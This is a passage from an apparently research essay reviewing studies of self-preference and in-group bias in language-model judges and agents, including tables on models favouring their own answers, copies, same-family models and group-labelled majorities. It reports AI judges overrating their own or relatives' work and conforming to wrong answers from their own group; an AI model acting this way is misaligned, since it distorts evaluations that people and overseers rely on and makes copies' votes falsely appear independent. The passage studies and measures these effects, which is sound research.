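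If models favour familiar text, agents on a forum may like each other's posts even when they run on models from different companies, because those models learned from similar data. An observer who counted each model as one independent voice would then still overestimate the number of separate opinions.

Another result fits familiarity better than recognition. In one comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a self-preference of 25.6 points, compared with 0.2 for the chat version. The base version of the closely related Llama 3 8B mostly could not tell its own writing from people's, so a base model can apparently favour its own answers without recognising them. However, base models are poor judges, so some of the 25.6 points may be error.

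### Text by models and text by people

If models share a preference for a certain kind of prose, they should also prefer it to what people write. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and the other by one of the same five models. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films.

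The researchers tried to give the writers comparable information. For products, GPT-4 reduced the seller's description to a list of features, and each model wrote a new description from that list. For papers, the models read the full text without its abstract and wrote a new abstract of about the same length. For films, the models had only the title and the year. The judges saw each pair in both orders and had to recommend one product, paper or film.

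Thirteen research assistants provided the human comparison, six for each task. They saw only the texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. These are the shares of choices that went to the machine-written version:

| Task | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
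| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The difference is very large for products and would probably remain with a better human sample, but there is no difference for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The researchers regard the human comparison as preliminary, and people actually buying a product might choose differently from research assistants. The models are all from 2024 or earlier.

Żatuchin used public data from Laurito and colleagues to test whether each judge favoured its own model's text most, which the original study had not tested. After accounting for the text's general appeal and the judge's general preference for machine-written text, the extra preference for its own model's text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of five points.

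The five models mostly preferred the same texts. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over people's at least 77% of the time. Across the three tasks, a model chose its own text more often than the other models did in 4 of 15 cases, compared with three expected by chance. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. The data are public, so anyone can check the calculation.

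A shared taste supports the idea that authorship doesn't matter much, but it is slightly harder to explain by perplexity. Each of the judges that Wataoka and colleagues tested found its own text the least surprising, so if perplexity drives the preference, each of these models should like its own text at least a little more than the others do. Perhaps the five models found one another's prose so easy to predict, compared with people's, that the difference was too small to detect. Or perhaps they all learned to value polish or enthusiasm, and predictability has little to do with it. Nobody measured perplexity in these experiments, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

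On a forum where models write nearly everything, a general preference for machine-written text would raise the scores of nearly all posts and hardly change their ranking. It would mainly hurt posts that people wrote themselves and had their agents publish.

### Retrieval and citation

Agents can also spread a view by citing it or using it in an answer. The closest evidence comes from systems that fetch passages for a model to use in its answers. Tan and colleagues (2024) gave four models questions with two passages each, one fetched from a collection of documents and one written by a model. In Żatuchin's reanalysis, the average lean towards the machine-written passage was 0.60 on the study's scale when the answering model had written it, 0.56 when a related model had, and 0.39 when an unrelated model had.

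This apparently strong self-preference, which extends to related models, may come from agreement with what the passages say. When a model writes a passage to answer a question, the passage reflects the model's own beliefs. The model may later rely on it because it agrees with the answer, whatever the style. In a forum, copies would likewise agree because they already shared the same beliefs, even if they had no preference for each other's text.

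Żatuchin also summarises work suggesting that style matters less in factual tasks. One study found self-preference when the prompts concerned style, but none when models had to answer factual questions from the passages. Another derived rules for which web content AI search systems prefer, and found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of them. These findings concern factual questions and web search, whereas an agent deciding whether to quote a post about the sacredness of memory has no correct answer to guide it. There is therefore little evidence that agents cite text because it is familiar.

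### Familiarity and quality

A critic can object that predictable text is often better text, so a judge that prefers low perplexity may just be recognising good writing. Clear sentences, correct grammar and an orderly argument all make the next word easier to guess. *Who Judges Matters* accepts that its measure of familiarity may partly capture quality that a judge has reason to value.

The usual reply is to compare models with people. If low perplexity were only a sign of quality, people and models should respond to it about equally, but four of the six judges in the Chatbot Arena study responded more strongly than people did. People also liked the machine-written product descriptions much less than the models did. The rewriting experiment by Chen and colleagues also supports this reply, because the judges' self-preference fell although the content stayed nearly the same.

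None of these replies fully separates familiarity from quality. People and models may value different things in a text for reasons unrelated to predictability, and rewriting two answers in one style may also even out the quality of their writing.

If the familiarity account is right, the posts most typical of a model should rise in the feed even when every account runs on that model, because some posts will always be more predictable than others. The community could give its most ordinary posts extra votes and pass over the unusual ones, along with any unusual opinions in them.

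## The view that most measured self-preference is judging error

A strong model that usually prefers its own answers may do so because they are right. A model that prefers its own wrong answer may be no better at recognizing the right answer than it was at producing it, and may have no bias toward its own work. On this view, most recorded self-preference consists of correct judgments and ordinary errors. Copies on a forum would then seldom give one another votes that they wouldn't also give to an equally good or equally mistaken post from anyone else.

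### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

Differences in answer quality can badly distort a simple measure of bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges from four model families compared answers from the same four families. The simple measure is the support a judge gives its own family's answers minus the support it gives everyone else's. By this measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points, and the judge from Yi, a family made by the Chinese company 01.AI, had none. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst, and across the families the measure had a 0.95 correlation with answer quality. The researchers then compared how much support different judges gave the same answers. The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 points more support than the other three judges did.

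Another way to account for answer quality is to use questions with known answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) did this with eleven judges, which compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions covered maths, general knowledge and Python programming, and judges could call a tie. The researchers calculated two figures from the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right. The deserved share is the proportion of a judge's votes for itself that went to a right answer. The undeserved rate is the proportion of a judge's own wrong answers that it voted for.

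| Judge | Deserved share, maths | Deserved share, knowledge | Undeserved rate, maths | Undeserved rate, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.8% | 33.3% | 32.7% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% | 88.8% | 34.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.0% | 41.2% | 57.5% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.3% | 84.1% | 86.2% | 73.5% |

Qwen2.5 72B does well on one figure and badly on the other because it is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly, and the other model answers the remaining five correctly. If the judge votes for itself on 93 of the 95 and on four of the five, 96% of its votes for itself are deserved, but it also votes for 80% of its own mistakes.

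The figure of 86.2% is probably too high. It is an unweighted average over seven opponents. Qwen2.5 72B voted for all of its own wrong answers against five of them, but only about half against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. Most of those five are weak models that can rarely have been right where Qwen was wrong, so the 100% rates against them probably come from a handful of questions. A later reanalysis, which used the judge's probabilities rather than its verdicts, found a rate of 54.1%.

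Some of these votes look like errors that a judge could catch. Qwen2.5 7B voted for 56.9% of its own wrong maths answers when it had to vote immediately, and for 19.3% when it first reasoned in writing.

### Outside judges as a standard

Many tasks have no answer key. For these, Chen and colleagues used the panel of three other models described earlier, and named their measure the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge. They assume that a judge's choice depends on the gap in quality between the two answers, δ, and on its bias towards its own, *b*:

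DBG = average of [σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ)]

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap in scores into a probability. If the two answers are equally good, a bias of 0.5 raises the judge's chance of choosing its own answer from 50% to 62%. If its own answer is already better by 2, the same bias raises the chance only from 88% to 92%. So with the same bias, a judge whose answers are clearly better or worse than its rival's will have a lower DBG score than a judge whose answers are about as good as its rival's.

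The panel's preferences can show which of two judges favours its own answers. When Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each compared their own answers with the other's, Qwen chose its own 52.3% of the time and Llama chose its own 50.0% of the time. These shares add up to more than 100%, whereas the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time and Llama's 45.5%. Compared with the panel, Qwen slightly underrated itself and Llama overrated itself by 4.5 points.

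Small models had the highest scores. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points, while Qwen2.5 14B scored only 2.1. Among the base versions of Llama 3.1, the 8B model scored 21.6 and the 70B model scored 0.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models are better judges and so assess quality more fairly.

But a small model could get a high DBG score without favouring itself, because the score corrects for the quality of the answers but not for the quality of the judge. A judge that votes at random will choose its own answer half the time. If the panel prefers that answer only 10% of the time, the judge's score is 40 points, close to Qwen2.5 0.5B's score.

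### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* also tries to correct for the judge's errors. Researchers measure undeserved self-preference on questions the judge answered incorrectly, and it is likely to judge answers to those questions badly too. Its vote may be close to a guess, or it may accept a plausible mistake no matter who made it. To check whether either explains the vote, one has to know how the same judge would vote on the same question if the wrong answer were not its own.

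The test begins with a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a rival's. The judge compares the two answers in both orders, and the researchers record the average probability it gives its own. They then find a third model whose answer to that question is also worse than the rival's, put that answer in place of the judge's, and have the judge vote again. The result for question *x* is

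Δ(*x*) = *s*(*x*, own answer, rival's answer) − *s*(*x*, third model's answer, rival's answer)

where *s* is the probability that the judge chooses the first of the two answers named. If several models qualify as the third model, the researchers average over them. They count only a positive average of Δ as self-preference, because the judge's trouble with hard questions should affect both terms about equally.

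For example, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers to general-knowledge questions an average probability of 62.0%, and gave other models' wrong answers to the same questions 42.7%. The difference is 19.3 points, so a little over two thirds of the 62.0% did not depend on whose answer it was.

The researchers reran four earlier studies in this way, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Mahbub and Feng, with 16 models and nine datasets. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Among the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in the main results, the excess was positive and statistically significant in 28 and zero or negative in 21.

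| Judge | Task | Own losing answers | Other models' losing answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | General knowledge | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | General knowledge | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Open-ended instructions | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
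| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Open-ended instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 |

Qwen2.5 0.5B, which had a DBG score of 41.7, was guessing. It gave a losing answer a probability of about 50% whether or not the answer was its own.

The 10.4% is the share of measured self-preference that exceeds the control, not the size of the bias. A judge that always voted for its own mistakes, and for other models' mistakes half the time, would be strongly biased, yet only half of its measured self-preference would exceed the control. The figure also seems to be a simple average of the results for each judge and dataset, leaving out the news summaries, so judges that were harder on their own mistakes than on other models' offset judges that favoured their own. The excess in percentage points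 is a better measure of the bias, and for some judges it is large.

The excess also grows with model size, at least among the Qwen models. On general knowledge, it rose from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 10.3 for the 7B, 12.9 for the 14B, 17.1 for the 32B and 19.3 for the 72B. On open-ended instructions, it was about zero for the two smallest models and 11.9 for the 32B. DBG scores fall with size because larger models judge better overall and have fewer losing answers to favour, but when a large Qwen model does lose, it favours its own answer more than a small model does.

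### Objections to the matched control

The control works only if the replacement is as bad as the answer it replaces. In maths, both answers are simply wrong. For news summaries, GPT-5 judged which of two summaries was better, but not by how much. The replacements for GPT-4's losing summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may have lost by less, which could explain why GPT-4 gave them so much more support than its own. On the BBC articles, the gap was wider for GPT-4, at −22.8 points, and slightly narrower for GPT-3.5, at −19.8. The result still counts against a strong self-preference on the task where researchers first described it in detail, but it is poor evidence that these models dislike their own writing.

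The researchers checked whether the replacements were comparable to the judge overall. A judge's win rate and the average win rate of its replacements had a correlation of 0.85. Including replacements from the judge's own family would have made the control too strict if judges also favoured mistakes by models in their own family, but leaving those replacements out barely changed the results.

The excess may also come from a judge favouring its own answer, whoever argues for it. If a judge's wrong answer is C and the replacement argues for D, the judge may vote for C more often for that reason alone. To test this, the researchers kept only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so that the replacement and the judge's own response differed only in reasoning and wording. An excess remained in some large models, so agreement with the answer does not fully explain their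 preference. Averaged over maths, general knowledge and code, it was 13 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 12 for Qwen2.5 32B and 8 for Qwen2.5 72B, but −3 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Judges were about as uncertain when they voted on their own losing answers as on other models', which the researchers take as another sign that self-preference wasn't driving the votes. This is weak evidence, because a judge that leans 70% towards its own answer is exactly as uncertain as one that leans 70% away from it.

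### Keeping the answer and changing the judge

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, is the best reply to the judging-error account. It tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practising American doctors had asked an online service. It then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, in random order and without being told which model wrote them. It also scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

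For each answer, the researchers calculated

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

Since first place is rank 1, a positive number means the writer ranked the answer higher than the other judges did. All the judges saw the same answer, so good writing alone does not make the number positive.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The ranks in this table follow from the study's win rates and rank biases.

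| Judge | Own answers' average rank from other judges | From the judge itself | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

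Judging error could explain the results for the two Qwen models, which Ansari and colleagues see as a clear case of self-preference. The models' answers were the weakest, and the models usually ranked them as weak, but still higher than the other judges did. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own in place 4.5 on average, which is too high for a weak answer. If Qwen3.8 27B ranked at random one time in eight and otherwise agreed with the other judges, it would show the same bias of about a third of a place.

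Random error can't explain the results for the strongest models. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so random errors by Opus would have moved them down, but Opus nearly always ranked them first. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in the middle, and guessing would have left them there, but Sol ranked them near the top. Across all eight judges, random errors should roughly cancel, because the average rank in a list of eight is always 4.5.

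The same test applies to *Who Judges Matters*. Yi's answers got 42.1% support from the other judges and 49.7% from the Yi judge, about what random choices would have given them. But support for Qwen's answers rose from 54.4% with the other judges to 62.0% with the Qwen judge, further from an even split.

When Ansari and colleagues removed the five criteria and had the judges rank answers to 100 questions by overall quality, the average bias was 1.26 places. When they told the judges which model had written each answer, on 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. So the judges favoured their own answers without being told which were theirs, and telling them didn't increase the bias.

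They also had each model play the doctor in 200 consultations with a simulated patient, then ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The bias was smaller than for single answers, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and it showed no clear trend as the conversations got longer.

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. It was probably strict with every answer, and only the ranks show that it was less strict with its own. An agent that rarely upvotes anything could likewise favour its copies without giving them many upvotes.

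On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers note that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show by itself that relatives favour each other. Combining this average with the one for judges' own answers gives a rough estimate of each effect. If a judge ranks its own answer *a* places higher than judges from other families do, and its relative's answer *b* places higher, the family figure is (*a* + *b*)/2 = 1.27. The figure for a judge's own answers is *a* − *b*/7 = 1.22, because the relative is one of the seven other judges. This gives about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its relative's. If that's right, most of the preference extends to a sibling model, which fits a shared style or a shared idea of good medical advice better than recognition of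 one's own text.

Other studies that adjust for quality also find that the bias depends on the judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared judges' ratings with human scores. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and also favoured those of other models in their families. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, and most of the remaining models showed little bias.

Doctors have not finished checking the answers in the medical study, so when GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own answer three places higher than the other seven judges do, those judges could be the ones in error. Each model also wrote only one answer per question and judged each list once, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary from run to run.

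### How both findings can be true

The matched control keeps the judge and the question the same and changes the writer, which removes the effect of the judge's general weakness on questions that are hard for it. The medical study instead keeps the answer the same and changes the judge, which removes the effect of the answer's quality as rated by other models. A model that favors advice listing every side effect will write such advice and then rank it highly. The medical study counts this as self-preference, though the model may have made no mistake and would rank another writer's long list just as highly.

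Such tastes can have little effect in maths, because a judge only has to decide which answer is right. This may be why self-preference exceeds the control by so little there. Three mid-sized models, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, were given both the maths test and a test of which of two answers was more truthful, where a panel of models set the standard. On average, their self-preference exceeded the control by about 1 point in maths and 11 points in truthfulness.

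The models also differ. The matched control covered models from 2025 or earlier, many of them small, whereas Ansari and colleagues used much newer ones. If the trend among the Qwen models holds elsewhere, newer and larger models should favour their own answers more. An older result in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* comes close to combining the two designs. Like the matched control, it keeps the judge the same and changes the writer, comparing how often judges wrongly passed failing outputs in medical conversations. GPT-5 still passed its own failures 1.54 times as often as those of unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick passed its own 0.71 times as often, so it judged its own outputs more strictly.

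So a strong model can rank its own answers higher than its peers do, even if most votes for a model's own mistakes would also have gone to another model's mistakes. The finding about mistakes means that the raw rate of undeserved votes can't be used to measure self-preference, but it doesn't show that the remaining preference is small in the models that most agents use today.

### Posts with no correct answer

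Nobody can mark a post about the sacredness of memory as right or wrong, so neither design applies directly to a forum. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* argues that results from checkable tasks should still hold for subjective ones, because the causes lie in the model's training and because even a persuasive essay makes checkable factual claims. This is plausible for a post that explains how an agent's memory files work, but much less so for one that calls those files holy.

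The matched control needs two posts that are equally bad by some outside standard. A panel of models could provide that standard, but the experiments on product descriptions showed that models share many preferences. If the whole panel favors the same earnest prose as the judge, its scores will count that preference as quality, and the measurement will miss a bias that still affects the votes.

The medical design is easier to replicate, because Claude and several other models could rate the same post by a Claude agent. But the result would be hard to interpret. Claude might rate the post higher because it prefers a copy's writing style, or because it already agrees that memory is sacred.

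Judging error can make copies agree. If one copy would miss a mistake in a post, the others will probably miss it too, and they may all upvote the post whoever wrote it. In the earlier example, fifty of the seventy votes came from prior agreement and five from self-preference. If judging error explains some of those five, those votes belong with the fifty. Moving them would not change the total or make the votes more independent.

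## The view that agents follow their group's label

The fourth account starts from what the reader believes about a post's author, whereas the first three start from the text, which a copy recognises, finds familiar or misjudges. An agent running on Claude may give a post more weight if it reads that another Claude agent wrote it, and a false statement about the author should have the same effect as a true one.

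Researchers can test this view by changing the name on a text while keeping the words the same. Earlier results were mixed. Swapping the labels reversed GPT-4's preference on only one of two collections of news summaries, and naming the writers in the medical study slightly reduced the bias.

### Following a wrong majority

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) removed nearly all of the text. It adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group give an obviously wrong answer. Asch's participants showed *conformity*, giving up their own answer for their peers' answer, about 32% of the time.

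In each trial, a model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it was right, it got the question again in a new conversation, below scripted answers from seven "participants" who all chose the same wrong letter and gave no reasons. The researchers counted how often the model switched to that letter. They tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks: a text version of Asch's line-judgment task, four sets of knowledge questions, three sets of logic puzzles and a set of harder reasoning questions.

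The model's instructions included one sentence stating its group, and a tag beside each answer showed the group of the participant who gave it. In some trials the groups were arbitrary and called Blue and Green. In others they were AI assistants and humans, or the model's own family and GPT models.

Without labels, conformity was 13.3%. Averaged over the three kinds of label, it rose to 16.7% when all seven participants belonged to the model's group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to the other group. In a second round, the researchers asked the models to reason in writing before answering, which lowered conformity without labels to 6.7%.

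| Groups | Own group | Other group | Own group, with reasoning | Other group, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |

The test with model families is the closest to the case of copies. Ten of the twelve models conformed more to their own family than to participants without labels, but the average rise from 13.3% to 16.4% was not statistically significant (p = 0.0864). This was because of one model, Llama 3.2 3B, which conformed 40.8% of the time without labels and less with every kind of label. No other model exceeded 16.9% without labels. When Llama 3.2 3B is excluded, the average rise is 4.4 points and significant (p = 0.0017). There are good reasons to treat this model separately, but the researchers could see the results when they did so, and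 I expect the rise to be smaller in a new set of models.

The evidence is stronger for the drop to 6.9% when the majority was GPT (p = 0.0068). GPT was the only other family in the test, so the models could have been discounting GPT in particular, but they discounted the meaningless Green group even more.

None of the other accounts can explain these results, because a single letter has no style for the model to recognise or find familiar, and the model had already answered each question correctly by itself. The effect is much smaller than in people. Soffer and colleagues cite a human version of the experiment in which conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group, and fell to 8% when it didn't.

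In another condition, one of the seven participants gave the right answer. In Asch's experiment, a single ally like this cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, an ally from the same group as the majority had almost no effect, while an ally from the opposite group strengthened the effect of the labels. Conformity rose to 21.4% when the model's own group was wrong and an outsider was right, and fell to 5.2% when outsiders were wrong and a member of the model's group was right. If the same thing happens in a forum with visible labels, a correct objection from a GPT agent could make Qwen agents more likely to stay with a mistake that other Qwen agents have made.

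Reasoning removed most of these effects. The differences between the model's own family and GPT were no longer significant, and an outside ally no longer pushed models towards their own group's wrong answer. An ally from a model's own group still helped the model resist wrong outsiders, lowering conformity to 3.9%. Many current models can reason before they act, but Soffer and colleagues point out that operators often limit reasoning to save money.

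The questions all had right answers that the model could find alone. Models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest, so a label might have more influence on a post about the sacredness of memory, a topic with no right answer. But each trial was a single exchange, and the models are small or old by current standards.

The groups that agents favor need not be model families. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas with different ages, jobs, interests and personalities. Each agent answered a question and then heard two different wrong answers, one from a peer with a similar persona and one from a peer with a different persona. Agents adopted the similar peer's answer more often, and the gap grew as the two peers became less alike. The gap came closest to zero when the researchers hid the personas. If this carries over to forums, a Claude agent written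 as a monk might side with a GPT agent written as a monk against a Claude agent written as a stockbroker.

### Telling a model who it is

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, changed the model's own label. They gave GPT-4o a list of positive and negative words and asked it to write either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each one. On ChatGPT's website, 98% of its answers favoured GPT, pairing it with positive words or Gemini with negative ones. Through the API, the interface that programmers use, 53% did, close to chance.

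The likely reason is that the website adds an instruction telling the model that it is ChatGPT, and the API doesn't. When the researchers asked GPT-4o through the API which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0, and so did Gemini 2.0 Flash. The question was leading, but a model that could reliably identify itself should have corrected it.

The researchers could therefore assign an identity with one line of instructions. They told each model either its real name or the name of the rival it was being compared with, and ran the word test 240 times for each combination. The table gives the share of answers that favoured the model's real name.

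| Model and comparison | Told its real name | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT against Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, GPT against Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini against GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini against Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

The preference followed the assigned name, even when the name was "Kingo", a model that doesn't exist. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models behaved in much the same way.

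The models may only have been playing the part they were told to play, so the researchers added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased. Gemini's preference didn't change and GPT-4o's fell only slightly. The models could still have been playing a part, because a model can follow both instructions by giving the answer it predicts ChatGPT would consider neutral. The researchers also replaced the model names with words such as "me" and "them", and both models favoured "me" even without an assigned identity. But people usually write well of themselves, so the models may only have learned to associate "me" with positive words.

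Word associations are also very different from votes, so Lehr and colleagues tested more practical decisions. The models rated a medical chatbot, security software built on one of the models, and a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another. In 20 of 24 comparisons, they rated the option that matched their assigned identity significantly higher. When GPT-4o was told in its instructions that it was ChatGPT, it rated the GPT-powered software 5.74 out of 7 and the Gemini-powered software 5.62. When it was told it was Gemini, the ratings were 5.60 and 5.88. Most of the differences were about this small.

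These experiments suggest that copies don't automatically count as members of one group. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes the configuration files that owners use for their agents. Two agents may both run on Claude while their files give them different names and characters and never mention Claude. Lehr and colleagues did not test whether an assigned identity changes how a model rates a copy's writing.

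### Reputation and citation

The name of a real model also carries a reputation. In the 2025 study *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini judged blog posts with true labels, false labels or no labels. The label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model wrote the post. Claude therefore appeared to favour itself, while Gemini judged its own posts harshly and gave up to 21 points more to posts labelled as Claude's.

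As *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* points out, such a result can't separate self-preference from a general belief that Claude writes well. The invented name Kingo avoids this problem because no model can have learned anything about its reputation.

Reputation may matter more when an agent decides what to cite. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which twelve models chose the better of two items with equivalent content but different sources, such as news stories from two outlets. The larger models had stronger preferences among sources, and their rankings were similar. Many of the preferences were sensible. For example, models chose a paper from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was health, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision.

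The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 news events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes made it stronger.

This is good evidence that a name can affect what an agent passes on, but it isn't evidence of self-preference. Models from different companies favoured many of the same well-known institutions, so a citation to one of them would appeal to nearly every agent. Most forum accounts have no such reputation, and even a famous source can lose appeal under an unfamiliar form of its name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on X. Follower counts are an uncertain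 substitute for reputation, since some models favoured sources with more followers and others those with fewer.

### Tests in which the label did little

Malacaria and Zhang (2026) found no average preference for plans labelled with a model's own name in *Structured but Fragile*. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each wrote plans for defending computer networks against seven kinds of attack, then graded the plans on a six-point scale without knowing which model had written each one. The researchers then labelled the plans with rotated names, so that Claude, for example, graded ChatGPT's plan under the name "Claude". They compared each grade with the one the same judge had given the plan when it was unlabelled, in 27 cases per judge.

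A judge's own name raised the grade by 0.33 points for ChatGPT and 0.11 for Claude, and lowered it by 0.26 for Gemini and 0.19 for Grok. The average change across judges was 0.0, and each judge's median change was zero. The study gives no margins of error, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT's preference is real. The comparison may also be slightly unfair, because judges first graded eight plans, including a deliberately bad one, but seem to have graded only the four models' plans in the second round. Judges were told to use at least three or four different grades, which could have lowered the grades of good plans in the second round and hidden a small preference.

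Claims about quality seem to influence models more than a shared name does. In the same study, calling the deliberately bad plan "optimal" raised its average grade from 1.76 to 3.44. Soffer and colleagues found a similar effect when they described participants as safety-aligned or safety-audited. A model that shared the description followed a wrong majority 23.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the ordinary group labels.

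Language models' stated trust in a source is a poor guide to which source they rely on. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. The models were then shown ten past predictions from each source, with one source right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and had to bet on one source. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, but most models bet on the algorithm more often than on the human. For predictions of student performance, they chose the algorithm 70% of the time.

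Those results date from 2024. When Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 models, the average difference in stated trust was close to zero, and the models usually bet on the better predictor. They still leaned slightly towards algorithms. Neither round used the name of the model's own family, but the change shows that findings about labels can go out of date quickly.

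### Copying what the group does

Chen (2026) argues in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that a label matters mainly because of the behaviour agents have seen go with it. Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, some with the log and some without. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to the member of its own group minus the points it gave to the member of the other group. The study tested fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

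The effect of the label alone depended on whether agents could keep points for themselves. When they had to give away all ten points, twelve of the OpenAI models showed large effects, with a median of about 6 points. The median fell to about 2 when agents could keep points, and the log of earlier rounds then made more difference than the label, adding about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 models. Agents extended this favouritism to strangers who carried their group's label.

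Chen replaced the log with scripts to find out what agents were learning from it. In one script, each group favoured its own members; in another, everybody divided the points equally; and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. The first two columns of figures below come from decisions with a label and no log. The last three come from decisions after a script, when agents could keep points.

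| Model | Label only, giving is free | Label only, giving has a cost | Groups favour themselves | Everybody shares equally | Own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
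| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

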